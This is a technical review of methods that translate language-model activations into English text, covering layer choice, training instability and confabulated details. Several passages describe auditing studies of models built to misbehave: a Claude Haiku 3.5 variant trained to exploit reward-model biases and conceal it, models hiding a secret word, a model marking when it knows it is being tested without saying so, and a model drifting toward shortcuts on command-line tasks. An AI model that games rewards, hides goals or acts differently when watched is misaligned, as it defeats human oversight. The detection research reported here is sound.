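# Translating Model Activations into Text: Layer Choice, Unstable Training and Invented Details

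## How activations are translated into text

Activation verbalization is a group of techniques that use one language model to describe another's internal state in ordinary English. It is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts interpretability with only observing what the networks output. Most interpretability tools return numbers or labels. For instance, a linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect one property in a model's internal state, such as whether a text is about sport. A verbalizer is any model that takes an internal state and produces text about it, which can mention a property that nobody thought to test for.

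This has already been useful in practice. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran a verbalizer over one such conversation and found references to a Russian-speaking user well before the first Russian word of the reply. Prompted by this clue, they searched for and found training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. The verbalizer's descriptions also contain plainly false claims about the text, and much of the research since has focused on when to believe them.

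### From a sentence to a vector

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, write out what happens in layer ℓ as two steps:

ĥ^ℓ = Attention(h^(ℓ−1)) + h^(ℓ−1)

h^ℓ = MLP(ĥ^ℓ) + ĥ^ℓ

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the old vector instead of replacing it, so each token position carries a running total from layer to layer, called the residual stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, describes layers that write features into narrow parts of the stream, where later layers read them. After the last layer, a projection turns the total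 into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. The model being studied is called the target model, and the layer the activation comes from is called the source layer. Qwen3-8B, an open model used in many of these experiments, has 36 layers, so a text of 1,000 tokens has 36,000 activations. A description usually concerns just one of them. That activation can still contain a good deal of information about the whole passage, because attention mixes in information from earlier tokens at every layer below.

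In one example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the opening line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and took the activation at the line break after it. It came from the layer their verbalizer for this model reads, two-thirds of the way up. They scaled this vector and put it in the verbalizer's prompt where an ordinary word's vector would go, inside a fixed instruction to describe the vector's content in four or five snippets. The verbalizer then wrote its answer one token at a time.

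The description of the activations was five short paragraphs about a playful children's verse with an animal and a carrot in it, and it repeatedly gave "rabbit" as the coming word. The prompt didn't mention a rabbit, but when Opus 4.6 finished the couplet, the line ended in "a starving rabbit". The description also included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", as though it were in the source text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents that phrase as an outright hallucination. The description was equally fluent about the rabbit and the jacket, but only the rabbit had anything to do with what the model did next.

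An editing experiment gives stronger evidence for the description's mention of a rabbit than the word's appearance in the next line does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed rabbits to mice in the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's residual stream at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, the couplet no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

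### Methods without training

No dataset pairs activations with correct English translations, and methods differ mainly in what they use instead. The methods that need the least compute use no substitute and rely on an existing model's ability to repeat or summarise what is in its prompt.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., January 2024) generalized this idea. A researcher runs a model on a second prompt, unrelated to the source text, and at a chosen layer replaces the vector at one position with the activation under study. The model then continues its computation. The procedure is defined by five choices: the second prompt, the position in it, the model that runs it, the layer where the vector is replaced, and a function that may transform the activation first (often it does nothing). If the prompt is "Tell me facts about X" and the activation is inserted at X, the continuation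 shows how the model interprets the activation. Given activations from successive layers for the last token of "Alexander the Great", the model described first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

The layers above the insertion point can add knowledge of their own, so a correct description shows only that the information can be decoded from the vector with their help, not that the vector stored all of it. The procedure does guarantee that no further information from the source text enters after the transfer.

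Chen and colleagues developed nearly the same approach at the same time. Their prompt consists of a placeholder, which the activation replaces, followed by a request such as "Please repeat the previous message". To test the method, they gave a model the story of a text-based game and asked for the state of an object, using only the activation at the object's last mention. The method recovered 60–80% of the information, about as much as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. However, each question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right.

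SelfIE also exposed a weakness that later methods have inherited. Suppose the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may hold that whole thought, or it may hold only "Mount Everest", with the remainder being what any language model would write after those two words. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word *t* of the output by a difference of probabilities:

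relevancy = P(t | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(t | prompt, earlier words)

A word that would have followed anyway scores near zero, however true it is.

A more basic problem with untrained methods is that language models haven't been trained to read a middle-layer activation in place of a word. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an unmodified copy of the target model activations in place of a word, it produced nonsense. In their review of earlier work, they judge training on examples to be substantially more effective than prompting alone.

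### Training on known answers

Training a verbalizer requires correct answers to compare its output with, and one way to get them is to put known information in the prompt. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) does this by placing an instruction, called a control, before an ordinary piece of dialogue. In one example, the user tells the assistant to make its next response a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, then asks whether it has any thought-provoking idea to discuss. A GPT model is given the control and writes questions and answers about it, such as "How does the assistant engage the user?" with the answer "By presenting logical paradoxes." Pan and colleagues then insert activations from the dialogue into a copy of the target model and fine-tune the copy to give these answers. This copy is the verbalizer, though they call it a decoder.

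An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained this way on a much broader scale. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) kept the LatentQA data and added two kinds of task. They recast seven classification datasets as yes-or-no questions ("Is this sentiment positive?"). They also trained the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations it received, a task that needs no human labels and works on any text. The training set had about a million examples, with activations taken from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up the target model. Each prompt to the oracle includes the number of the source layer, one placeholder per activation, and the researcher's question.

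The most telling test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The word does not appear in the prompt. From the activations alone, the oracle named it 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability technique. That accuracy is poor for a measuring instrument, but a verbalizer that could only paraphrase the prompt could have reached it only by guessing from the hints.

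Supervised training requires questions whose answers are already known. Researchers can create these by planting an instruction or labelling the sentiment of a review, but they can't supply the correct answer to "what is this model computing at this token?" because that is what they are trying to find out. Even an oracle that performs well on planted answers must therefore generalise to questions like this one, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this reliance on generalisation the central limit of the supervised methods.

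### Training on reconstruction

Someone who reads only English can test a translator of Chinese by having a second translator turn the English back into Chinese and comparing the result with the original. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) applies this test to activations. One model translates an activation vector into text, and a second rebuilds the vector from that text. The training signal is how close the rebuilt vector is to the original, so nobody has to know what the vector means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic independently arrived at nearly the same design, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had sketched a similar one in a 2023 proposal under the name "Consistency Lens".

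Anthropic's version is the natural language autoencoder, or NLA. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and rebuilds the input from the code. In the sparse autoencoders that interpretability researchers have used for some years, the code is a weighted list of learned vectors, and people or models must work out afterwards what each vector stands for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an NLA as using an English description instead of this list.

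An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer has the full architecture of the target model and turns the activation into a description, as in the rabbit example. The reconstructor has the same architecture but stops at the source layer. It receives the description inside a fixed prompt and produces a vector at the prompt's last token. Because this vector comes from a model processing a description, while the original activation comes from a model partway through the original passage, a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) converts the vector into the reconstructed activation.

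Write h for the original activation, z for a description that the verbalizer produces from it, and ĥ for the vector that the reconstructor builds from z. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the expected squared distance between original and reconstruction:

L = E ‖h − ĥ‖²

The average covers activations from a large body of text and the different descriptions the verbalizer might write for each one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length one.

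Training has three stages:

1. The verbalizer learns, by ordinary supervised training, to produce a ready-made summary when it receives an activation.
2. The reconstructor learns the reverse from the same pairs, producing the activation when it receives the summary.
3. Both models train together on the loss above, with no summaries.

The supervised stages, called the warm start, use summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which is given the text up to the chosen token but not the activation. It is told to describe the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next token. The verbalizer therefore starts out imitating another model's well-informed guesses, based only on the text, about a model's internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and they observe that the summaries' style, short paragraphs with topic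 headings, persists through the rest of training.

In the joint stage, the reconstructor produces a vector from a description, and training adjusts its weights to bring that vector closer to the target. The verbalizer can't learn this way, because its output is a string of separately chosen words and its weights affect the loss only by making some strings more likely than others. It learns by reinforcement learning instead. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each gets a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖². The training algorithm (GRPO) then makes the better-scoring descriptions more probable, while a KL penalty limits how far the wording can drift.

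Chalnev's system differs from an NLA mostly in its details. It reads the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, writes at most 128 tokens where an NLA may write nearly 500, and scores a reconstruction by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. The difference in warm starts may matter more. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) contrasts Chalnev's verbalizer, which is first trained on question answering and predicting nearby tokens, with the NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor, which are both first trained on a teacher's descriptions. Chalnev suspects that reconstruction training reinforces whatever the verbalizer already does, so a verbalizer that starts by guessing the source text will keep guessing it.

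*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a paper from outside Anthropic, applies the NLA recipe to Qwen3-8B at layer 24, again two-thirds of the way up the model.

### What the reconstruction score measures

A raw squared error means little until one knows how much activations vary in the first place. NLA researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

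FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the mean squared distance of activations from their average is 0.60 and the mean squared error of the reconstructions is 0.18, the error is 0.18 / 0.60 = 30% of the error from always returning h̄, and the FVE is 0.70. The score is negative when the reconstructions are worse than always returning h̄.

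Cosine and FVE scores from different papers can't be compared directly, because only FVE subtracts what a constant guess would achieve. This subtraction can make a large difference. For vectors of length one, the mean squared distance from the average equals 1 − ‖h̄‖², so a spread of 0.60 implies an average vector of length 0.63. Activations like these share a large common component, and always answering with its direction would give a mean cosine similarity of 0.63 without using any information from the individual activation. Chalnev reports a cosine similarity of around 0.8. If the spread in that system were also 0.60 (the real value may well differ) and the reconstructions also had length one, 0.8 would mean a squared error of 0.40 and an FVE of only 0.33.

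The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically have an FVE of 0.3–0.4 after the warm start alone and reach 0.6–0.8 when training is finished. FVE rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the total number of steps by about the same factor. On Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

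The loss rewards any string of words from which the reconstructor can rebuild the vector, whether or not the words are readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and credit the warm start and the KL penalty with keeping the text in plain English. In one of Chalnev's examples, the source text was a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, but the description had Sarah giving away marbles. It kept the general situation, a female character handing over a counted number of objects, but got every detail wrong.

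### Four faults that look alike

A person who reads a bad description sees only the text, and quite different faults can produce similar text.

If the source layer is badly chosen, the vector may not contain what the researcher is looking for, and no verbalizer can recover it. It is easy to blame the layer wrongly, though, because a verbalizer can also miss information that is present. Chalnev fed Qwen3-8B expressions such as "4 * 7 = " and had the verbalizer describe the activation at the end. On 50 problems with two-digit answers, it never produced the right number. Yet a linear probe on the same activations, taken from layer 18 of 36, identified the first digit every time. At least that digit was in the vector, so the layer being too early doesn't fully explain the failure. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) likewise distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activation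 from whether an activation oracle can put it into words.

A failed training run damages the verbalizer, which affects its descriptions whatever the input. The reconstruction score may not reveal the failure. In early NLA experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE was still rising.

Invented details (confabulations) such as the white jacket occur even when the layer is suitable and the training went well. They are specific and read as smoothly as the true claims around them. A description can contain several and still be right about the subject of the text.

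*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the public Qwen3 oracles often answer too vaguely to be falsifiable. Counting false statements would miss this problem, because such answers contain nothing that can be shown to be false. When the researchers pressed the oracle for specifics, it hallucinated confidently.

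## Choosing the layer to read

A natural language autoencoder reads one layer of the target model, which its makers must choose before training. Switching to another layer later requires training a new verbalizer and a new reconstructor. The three main Claude verbalizers of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the layer two-thirds of the way up the model. The open verbalizers that Anthropic offers through the website Neuronpedia do the same, reading layer 53 of 80 in Llama 70B and layer 41 of 62 in Gemma 27B.

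A layer can disappoint for four reasons:

- The information is not in the vector at that layer.
- The vector holds it in a form that this verbalizer has not learned to read.
- The verbalizer can read it, but fills its short description with other content.
- The description is correct, but the model's behaviour depends on a different layer.

When a description leaves something out, the omission doesn't show whether the information was missing from the layer, present but unreadable, or displaced by other details. The cause matters because further training on the same layer can't recover information the layer lacks, and moving to another layer helps only if that layer contains it.

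### Average scores across layers

Activations from the upper half of the model usually give better translations when results are averaged over many texts, but nobody has found one best depth. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) compared activations from layers 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 and 33 of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. The training loss fell steadily at every one of these depths, so even layer 3 contains some information that a verbalizer can learn to put into words. Layer 27 gave the closest match to the reference answers, but the middle-to-late layers had only a mild advantage.

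Activation oracles show a similarly shallow peak in performance across layers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on single layers of Qwen3-8B and compared them on AObench, their own set of tests. Layer 22, at 62% of the model's depth, scored highest. It beat layer 18, the halfway point, by 0.025 on a chance-adjusted scale where the original training recipe scores 0.244. They suggest a default depth of about 65%, but warn that the best depth may change with the model and the application.

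In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison, testing several existing methods and their own, AVPO, on two target models. In AVPO, one model writes a guess at the source text and a separate model answers from that guess. They gave each verbalizer the activation at the last token of a text of at most 64 tokens, then asked one question about the text's gist and one about a detail. For each method, they picked the layer that did best on a separate set of validation texts. The table combines these layer choices with the two results above.

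| Target model | Verbalizer | Best layer | Approximate depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Activation oracle | 27 | 84% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LatentQA | 27 | 84% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AVPO | 31 | 97% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Mistral-Small-24B (40 layers) | Activation oracle | 19 | 48% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Mistral-Small-24B | LatentQA | 39 | 98% | Zhao and colleagues |
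| Mistral-Small-24B | AVPO, text written by Mistral | 39 | 98% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Mistral-Small-24B | AVPO, text written by Qwen3-4B | 34 | 85% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B (36 layers) | Universal activation verbalizer | 27 | 75% | *Universal Activation Verbalizer* |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | Activation oracle | 22 | 62% | Bauer and colleagues |

The two Mistral rows for the activation oracle and LatentQA are the hardest to fit to a general rule. Both methods train a copy of the target model to answer questions about its activations, and they reach similar scores (0.50 and 0.52 out of 1), but one does best with a layer halfway up the model and the other with a layer at the top. Changing only the verbalizer, the model that writes the text, moves AVPO's best layer from 39 to 34. The best layer therefore depends on the target model, verbalizer and training together, so a researcher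 can't look it up for the target model alone.

A method can have a best layer even if it fails at every layer. Patchscopes, which involves no training, did best on Mistral at layer 4, where it scored only 0.017.

The best layer probably also depends on what is being tested. Zhao and colleagues ask about the source text, whereas AObench is meant to reward reading the model's own reasoning and make it hard to piece together answers from nearby words. This may partly explain why the best layer is often near the top in Zhao and colleagues' tests and at 62% depth on AObench, although the target models also differ. Investigators often care about one particular concept, and an average over thousands of ordinary texts can hide a large difference between layers for that concept.

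### Information missing at one depth

The vector at a given layer can contain only what the layers up to that point have computed or copied from earlier tokens, so early layers are poor places to look for conclusions. Later layers can lose information, because each layer adds an update to the running total and an update can cancel something already there. A concept may therefore be present only in a range of layers.

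Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encountered what looks like such a band while auditing a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier researchers had trained this variant to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. Its training data included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

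An NLA reading a layer just before the midpoint mentioned the general concept of reward-model bias and sometimes named the Oxford study, even when the prompt was as generic as "What is your hidden goal?" NLAs trained two-thirds of the way up did not produce these terms, though they often mentioned individual biases. An investigator using only the later layer would have learned about several of the model's biases but not what connected them.

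The result shows that the later NLAs would have misled an auditor, but not exactly why. The concept may be gone by two-thirds of the way up the model. Earlier work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues supports this explanation, as it found a feature for reward-model bias near the midpoint and none at later layers. But a feature search can miss a concept that the model stores in an unexpected form, so the concept may still be present at the later layer. The NLA there may have described the individual biases instead because they took up more of the vector.

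The researchers read the middle layer because Lindsey and colleagues had already found the feature there. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have no such hint and would probably start two-thirds of the way through.

Changing the depth doesn't always help. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its final response when it recognised that it was being tested, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. The symbol gives researchers a label for each response, which they normally lack. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations taken before it appeared. They gave activation oracles vectors from 25%, 50% and 75% of the depth and asked whether the model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment. They also tried ten linear probes, choosing the best layer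 for each with separate data, and 22 readouts from another tool that maps activations to vocabulary words. None of these methods consistently beat chance.

Too many methods, layers and positions failed for one badly chosen layer to be the whole explanation, but these failures don't prove that the information was absent. Donnelly and colleagues built all their tools on the original Qwen model and then applied them to the retrained one, whose activations may differ in relevant ways. They also took activations before the symbol appeared, so some may have come from a point where the model had not yet recognised the test.

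Some information may be missing from the activations at every layer. In one test from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Qwen3-8B sees 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model gets this last question wrong, a judge reads the NLA's description and estimates whether the model would have answered correctly without the square. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and feeding the verbalizer many layers instead of one didn't raise them. The proposed explanation is that activations carry little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. That seems plausible, because a model has no obvious need to compute its answer to a prompt it wasn't given.

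A properly controlled linear probe can settle some of these cases by showing that the information is present, as it did for the first digit in Chalnev's arithmetic test. If the probe fails, the information may be missing or stored in a way that a linear classifier can't pick up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that an NLA could in principle read such nonlinear information.

### Layers the verbalizer has not learned to read

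Layers of the same model don't all store information in the same way. The same property may correspond to one direction in layer 10's vectors and another in layer 25's, so a verbalizer trained on one layer may misread another. Training can remove this limitation of the verbalizer. In the Qwen3-4B comparison above, mappings were usable at layers from 3 to 33 when the training covered those layers. Activation oracles avoid part of the problem by learning from three depths at once, with the layer's number in the prompt.

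A self-published reproduction of the NLA recipe tested how far from its training layer a verbalizer still works. It fed a verbalizer trained on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B activations from all 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, on 2,000 texts from sources including Wikipedia, GitHub and Reddit. As a control, it scored mismatched pairs, in which the description came from one text and the activation from another. A score above this control means the description contains information specific to its own text.

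Between layers 10 and 25, the reconstructions had a cosine similarity above 0.50 with the true activations, and the fraction of variance explained stayed positive. When each reconstruction was compared with 500 activations from the same layer, the correct one ranked in the top ten more than 40% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. At layers 0, 1 and 27, the reconstructions did no better than the mismatched pairs. Activations grow longer in deeper layers, so the test was repeated with every vector rescaled to the typical length at layer 20. The results hardly changed, which suggests that they depend on the direction of the vectors and not their length.

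Low scores in this experiment are hard to interpret, because it scored the descriptions through a reconstructor, and the write-up describes only one, trained to produce layer-20 vectors. Even if the verbalizer described a layer-5 activation perfectly, this reconstructor would tend to build the layer-20 vector for that text, which would match the layer-5 original poorly. A low score could therefore come from the verbalizer or the reconstructor. The scores above the control are more trustworthy, since the mismatched pairs went through the same reconstructor. Layers 0 and 1 may also have failed because they contain little beyond the current token. This is one unreviewed experiment on one small model, and the range from layer 10 to layer 25 may not carry over to others.

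*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* compares layers without relying on a reconstructor, by having a judge look for the answer in the NLA's text. One comparison used the models that hint at a secret word without stating it. For six of the twenty words (snow, ship, moon, jump, smile and flag), an NLA trained only on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. The researchers also added concepts to the model's activations at layer 12, and the NLA mentioned them more often when it read layer 12 or 18 than when it read layer 24.

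A verbalizer thus does not always work best on activations from the layer it was trained on. Another layer's activations can work better, despite their unfamiliar format, if they carry the information much more strongly. But these results don't show that earlier layers are better in general, because the effect was clear for only some of the secret words and the added concepts were inserted at layer 12 by design.

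Another possible fix is to translate between layers. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which explains the learned vectors of sparse autoencoders, trains an adapter on aligned pairs of representations from a source layer and a target layer. Such an adapter is much smaller than a new verbalizer, but it can only convert what the source layer contains, so it would not have brought back a concept that had disappeared by two-thirds of the way up the model.

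### Content that loses its place in the description

An NLA's description has a length limit, and reconstruction training favours content that accounts for a lot of the vector. If a concept contributes a component of length c to an activation of length n, at right angles to everything else, leaving it out of the reconstruction adds a squared error of (c/n)² times the activation's squared length. Omitting a concept that makes up a tenth of the length therefore adds only a hundredth of the squared length, however important the concept is to an investigator.

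The concepts added at layer 12 can make up a smaller share of the activation at later layers even if no layer erases them, because activations generally get longer with depth. The researchers made the added vector as long as a typical activation at layer 12. If the two are at right angles, the concept makes up half of the squared length of their sum. Now suppose that typical activations are three times as long by layer 24, and that no layer in between strengthens or removes the concept. The concept then makes up only a tenth of the squared length.

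Crowding out is hard to prove because it requires showing that the verbalizer could have mentioned the missing content. The best evidence comes from following the same kind of NLA through training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tracked twelve training runs, measuring whether descriptions mentioned a plausible method for solving a maths problem and whether they revealed the period in which a book was written. Both scores rose early in training and then declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. The target model had not changed, so its activations still held the same information, which earlier verbalizers had been able to report.

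The paper attributes the decline to longer training, which it says replaces this content with details that help reconstruction more. The decline is consistent with that explanation, but a verbalizer might also lose an ability during training for other reasons. A researcher who saw only the finished verbalizer could easily have blamed layer 24 for the missing content.

Sampling several descriptions of the same activation is an easy check, since content that one description barely leaves out may appear in another. Researchers can also ask an activation oracle directly about the suspected content, but the question itself suggests an answer, so a "yes" is weaker evidence than an unprompted mention by an NLA.

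### Reading several layers at once

If different layers hold different information, one option is to give the verbalizer vectors from several layers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* trained an NLA whose verbalizer receives 28 vectors for a single token, one from each of layers 8 to 35 of Qwen3-8B. The reconstructor still rebuilds only the vector from layer 24. This version was better than the single-layer one at revealing the six secret words that had been easier to read from earlier layers, and at mentioning the concepts added at layer 12. It did about as well or better on the other tests.

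The improvement on the added concepts is unsurprising, because the new verbalizer had access to the layer where the researchers added them. The secret words are better evidence, because the researchers did not place them at any particular layer. However, they chose these six words because the single-layer NLA read them better from early layers.

The reward covers only layer 24, so content that the verbalizer sees at layer 12 is rewarded only if it also helps to rebuild the layer-24 vector. The researchers therefore tried rewarding the reconstruction of layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 together, in two versions. One added extra tokens to the reconstructor's input and predicted each layer from its own token. The other predicted each layer from the same depth of the reconstructor. Neither did clearly better than rebuilding layer 24 alone. In these tests, the verbalizer seems to have benefited from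 reading more layers, but not from being rewarded for reconstructing more of them. If another layer makes a concept easy to recognise, even a faint trace of it at layer 24 may be enough to make it worth mentioning.

The evidence on activation oracles is less consistent. Bauer and colleagues report that feeding an oracle activations from five neighbouring layers, 21 to 25, worked better than using the best single layer, with a gain of 0.05 on AObench against 0.025 for layer 22 alone. The largest improvement came on tasks that ask how a fine-tuned model differs from the original. The extra vectors lengthen the oracle's input and slow training, and Bauer and colleagues say that a single layer at about 65% of the model's depth gives most of the benefit.

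Yet the abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, presents multi-layer oracles as a preliminary negative result because they reduce the training loss without substantially improving results on later tests. The two texts agree that extra layers help with the training task but differ on how useful this is. One likely reason for such a gap is that much of an oracle's training consists of predicting nearby tokens. More layers can make those tokens easier to recover without adding information about the model's reasoning. Neighbouring layers also contain much of the same information, because each layer's vector is the previous layer's plus an update.

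Until other groups repeat these comparisons, multi-layer input looks most useful when a researcher has reason to think the important content is outside the usual layer. Using only that layer loses little for ordinary reading.

### A readable layer that does not drive behaviour

A verbalizer can correctly describe an activation at a layer where changing that activation has no effect on the model's behavior. This matters when someone uses the description to explain or change that behavior.

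The rhyme experiment from the previous section gives an example. Besides steering Opus 4.6 from rabbits towards mice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried something more direct, called patching. They threw away the original activation at the line break and put the reconstruction of the edited description in its place, scaled to the same length:

h → ‖h‖ · ĥ_edit / ‖ĥ_edit‖

The patch didn't change the rhyme on Opus 4.6. The same kind of patch consistently made the line end in "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, the model in which Lindsey and colleagues had first studied this couplet. The NLA for Haiku 3.5 read the layer where the earlier work had located the planning.

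A model can still write "rabbit" after a patch makes the vector at the line break describe a mouse, because the patch changes the line break's vectors only from the source layer upwards. When the model writes the second line, attention in the lower layers can read the line break's original vectors, so the model can still use the plan if it was already present there. It can also use the vectors at other tokens, such as "carrot" and "grab it", which the patch doesn't change.

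Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that steering only partly succeeded because the plan may matter most at a different layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may not survive reconstruction well. They think similar reasons may apply to patching. Imperfect reconstruction could plausibly affect patching, which discards everything about the original activation that the description didn't convey, whereas steering keeps the original and adds to it. The comparison with Haiku 3.5 suggests that the choice of layer is the reason, but doesn't prove it, because the two experiments differ in model as well as depth. Patching Opus 4.6 at several depths, each with its own NLA, would separate the effect of depth from that of the model.

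The description could still be correct even though the patch failed. Strong enough steering at the same place and layer removed "rabbit", so the layer has some influence on the rhyme. But the failed patch means that a correct description of a plan is not by itself evidence that the model's next words depend on that copy of the plan.

### Choosing a layer without knowing the answer

In most of these cases, someone knew what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues had found the reward-model feature, and the researchers who planted a secret word or added a concept could check whether it turned up. Someone investigating an unexplained behaviour has to choose a layer before finding out whether it was a good choice.

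A layer between 60% and 75% of the model's depth is a reasonable place to start. The Claude verbalizers have produced useful findings in that range, and both single-layer comparisons on Qwen models peak there. Higher layers may be better for recovering the text itself, based on Zhao and colleagues' scores. Also reading near the midpoint may help find a general idea behind several specific habits, based on a single case, the audit of Haiku 3.5.

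A researcher who already has an NLA can try it on other layers before training a second one. The verbalizers for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave informative descriptions of layers they hadn't trained on. If the descriptions of a nearby layer contain new content, that layer is worth investigating further. Missing content at a distant layer is only weak evidence about that layer, because the verbalizer may be unable to read it. It also helps to include mismatched pairs of descriptions and texts, to check whether the descriptions still relate to their own texts.

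The reconstruction score (FVE) is a poor guide to which layer to pick. It divides the error by how much activations vary at that layer, and the structure of that variation changes with depth. In the Qwen2.5-7B experiment, the few main directions used for plotting accounted for 45% of the variance at layer 5 but only 9% at layer 20. A description that conveyed only an activation's position along those directions could therefore reach an FVE of 0.45 at layer 5 but only 0.09 at layer 20. A higher score at the earlier layer might mean only that its activations are simpler.

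Probes are a better guide if the data are balanced. *Where models change their minds*, by Labelbox, a company that sells training data, describes an attempt to choose a layer of Gemma 3 27B for an NLA. The researchers wanted to find where the model turns towards taking shortcuts in command-line tasks, and early experiments pointed to layer 61, at the very top of the model. When they controlled for the task and other factors, the signal became weak and spread out over the layers. The peak at layer 61 seems to have come at least partly from differences between the tasks. Labelbox's firmest result, which came from the model's behaviour, was that the model's course depended heavily on how it reacted to the first feedback from the terminal.

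Researchers can also compare layers by adding a known concept to the activations, or fine-tuning a copy of the model to keep a secret, and checking at which layers the verbalizer can report it. The planted concept or secret needs to resemble the real target, because even the secret words differed in which layer showed them best. Adding a concept at layer 12 will also bias the comparison towards a verbalizer that reads layer 12.

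When a layer seems to give poor descriptions, the problem may be the choice of token. In the secret-word models, descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning, and the average score rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when they supplied the last 50 activations instead of only the final one. It makes sense to try several positions at one layer before concluding that the layer is wrong.

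Reading more layers also creates more chances to be misled. If a suspicious theme appears by accident in 4% of descriptions, and layers are independent, someone who reads one description from each of ten layers has a 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, chance of seeing it at least once. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the investigator still shouldn't pick the most striking of the ten descriptions and report it as though it were the only one. Zhao and colleagues and Donnelly and colleagues both avoided this by choosing layers on different data from the data they used for their results. An investigator with a single puzzling transcript can do something similar by first choosing a layer using comparable transcripts.

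If the question is what caused the behaviour, the last step is to steer or patch the activation at the chosen layer and check whether the output changes as the description predicts. If it doesn't, the investigator can repeat the intervention at earlier layers and at other tokens before rejecting the description.

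## Feeding the vector into the verbalizer

A copy of the target model that hasn't been trained as a verbalizer produces nonsense when an activation replaces a word in its input, because its first layer was trained on token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent vocabulary entries. An activation from the upper half of the model usually has a much larger norm than an embedding and points in directions the lower layers haven't learned to process. The upper layers are better suited to processing it, but it has to pass through the lower layers first.

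If it arrives too faint or distorted, the text will be vague or wrong.

### Replacing an embedding or adding to an early layer

An NLA's prompt contains a placeholder token where the vector goes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace that token's embedding x with the activation h, scaled to a fixed length α:

x → α · h / ‖h‖

In an activation oracle, the placeholder is a question mark, which passes through the first two layers as usual. Karvonen and colleagues then add the activation to the vector x that those layers have produced:

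x → x + ‖x‖ · h / ‖h‖

The added vector has the same norm as x, so activations from any layer or model are added at the same strength without setting a scale for each source. Karvonen and colleagues chose addition because replacing x, as LatentQA does, made the activations grow excessively during training.

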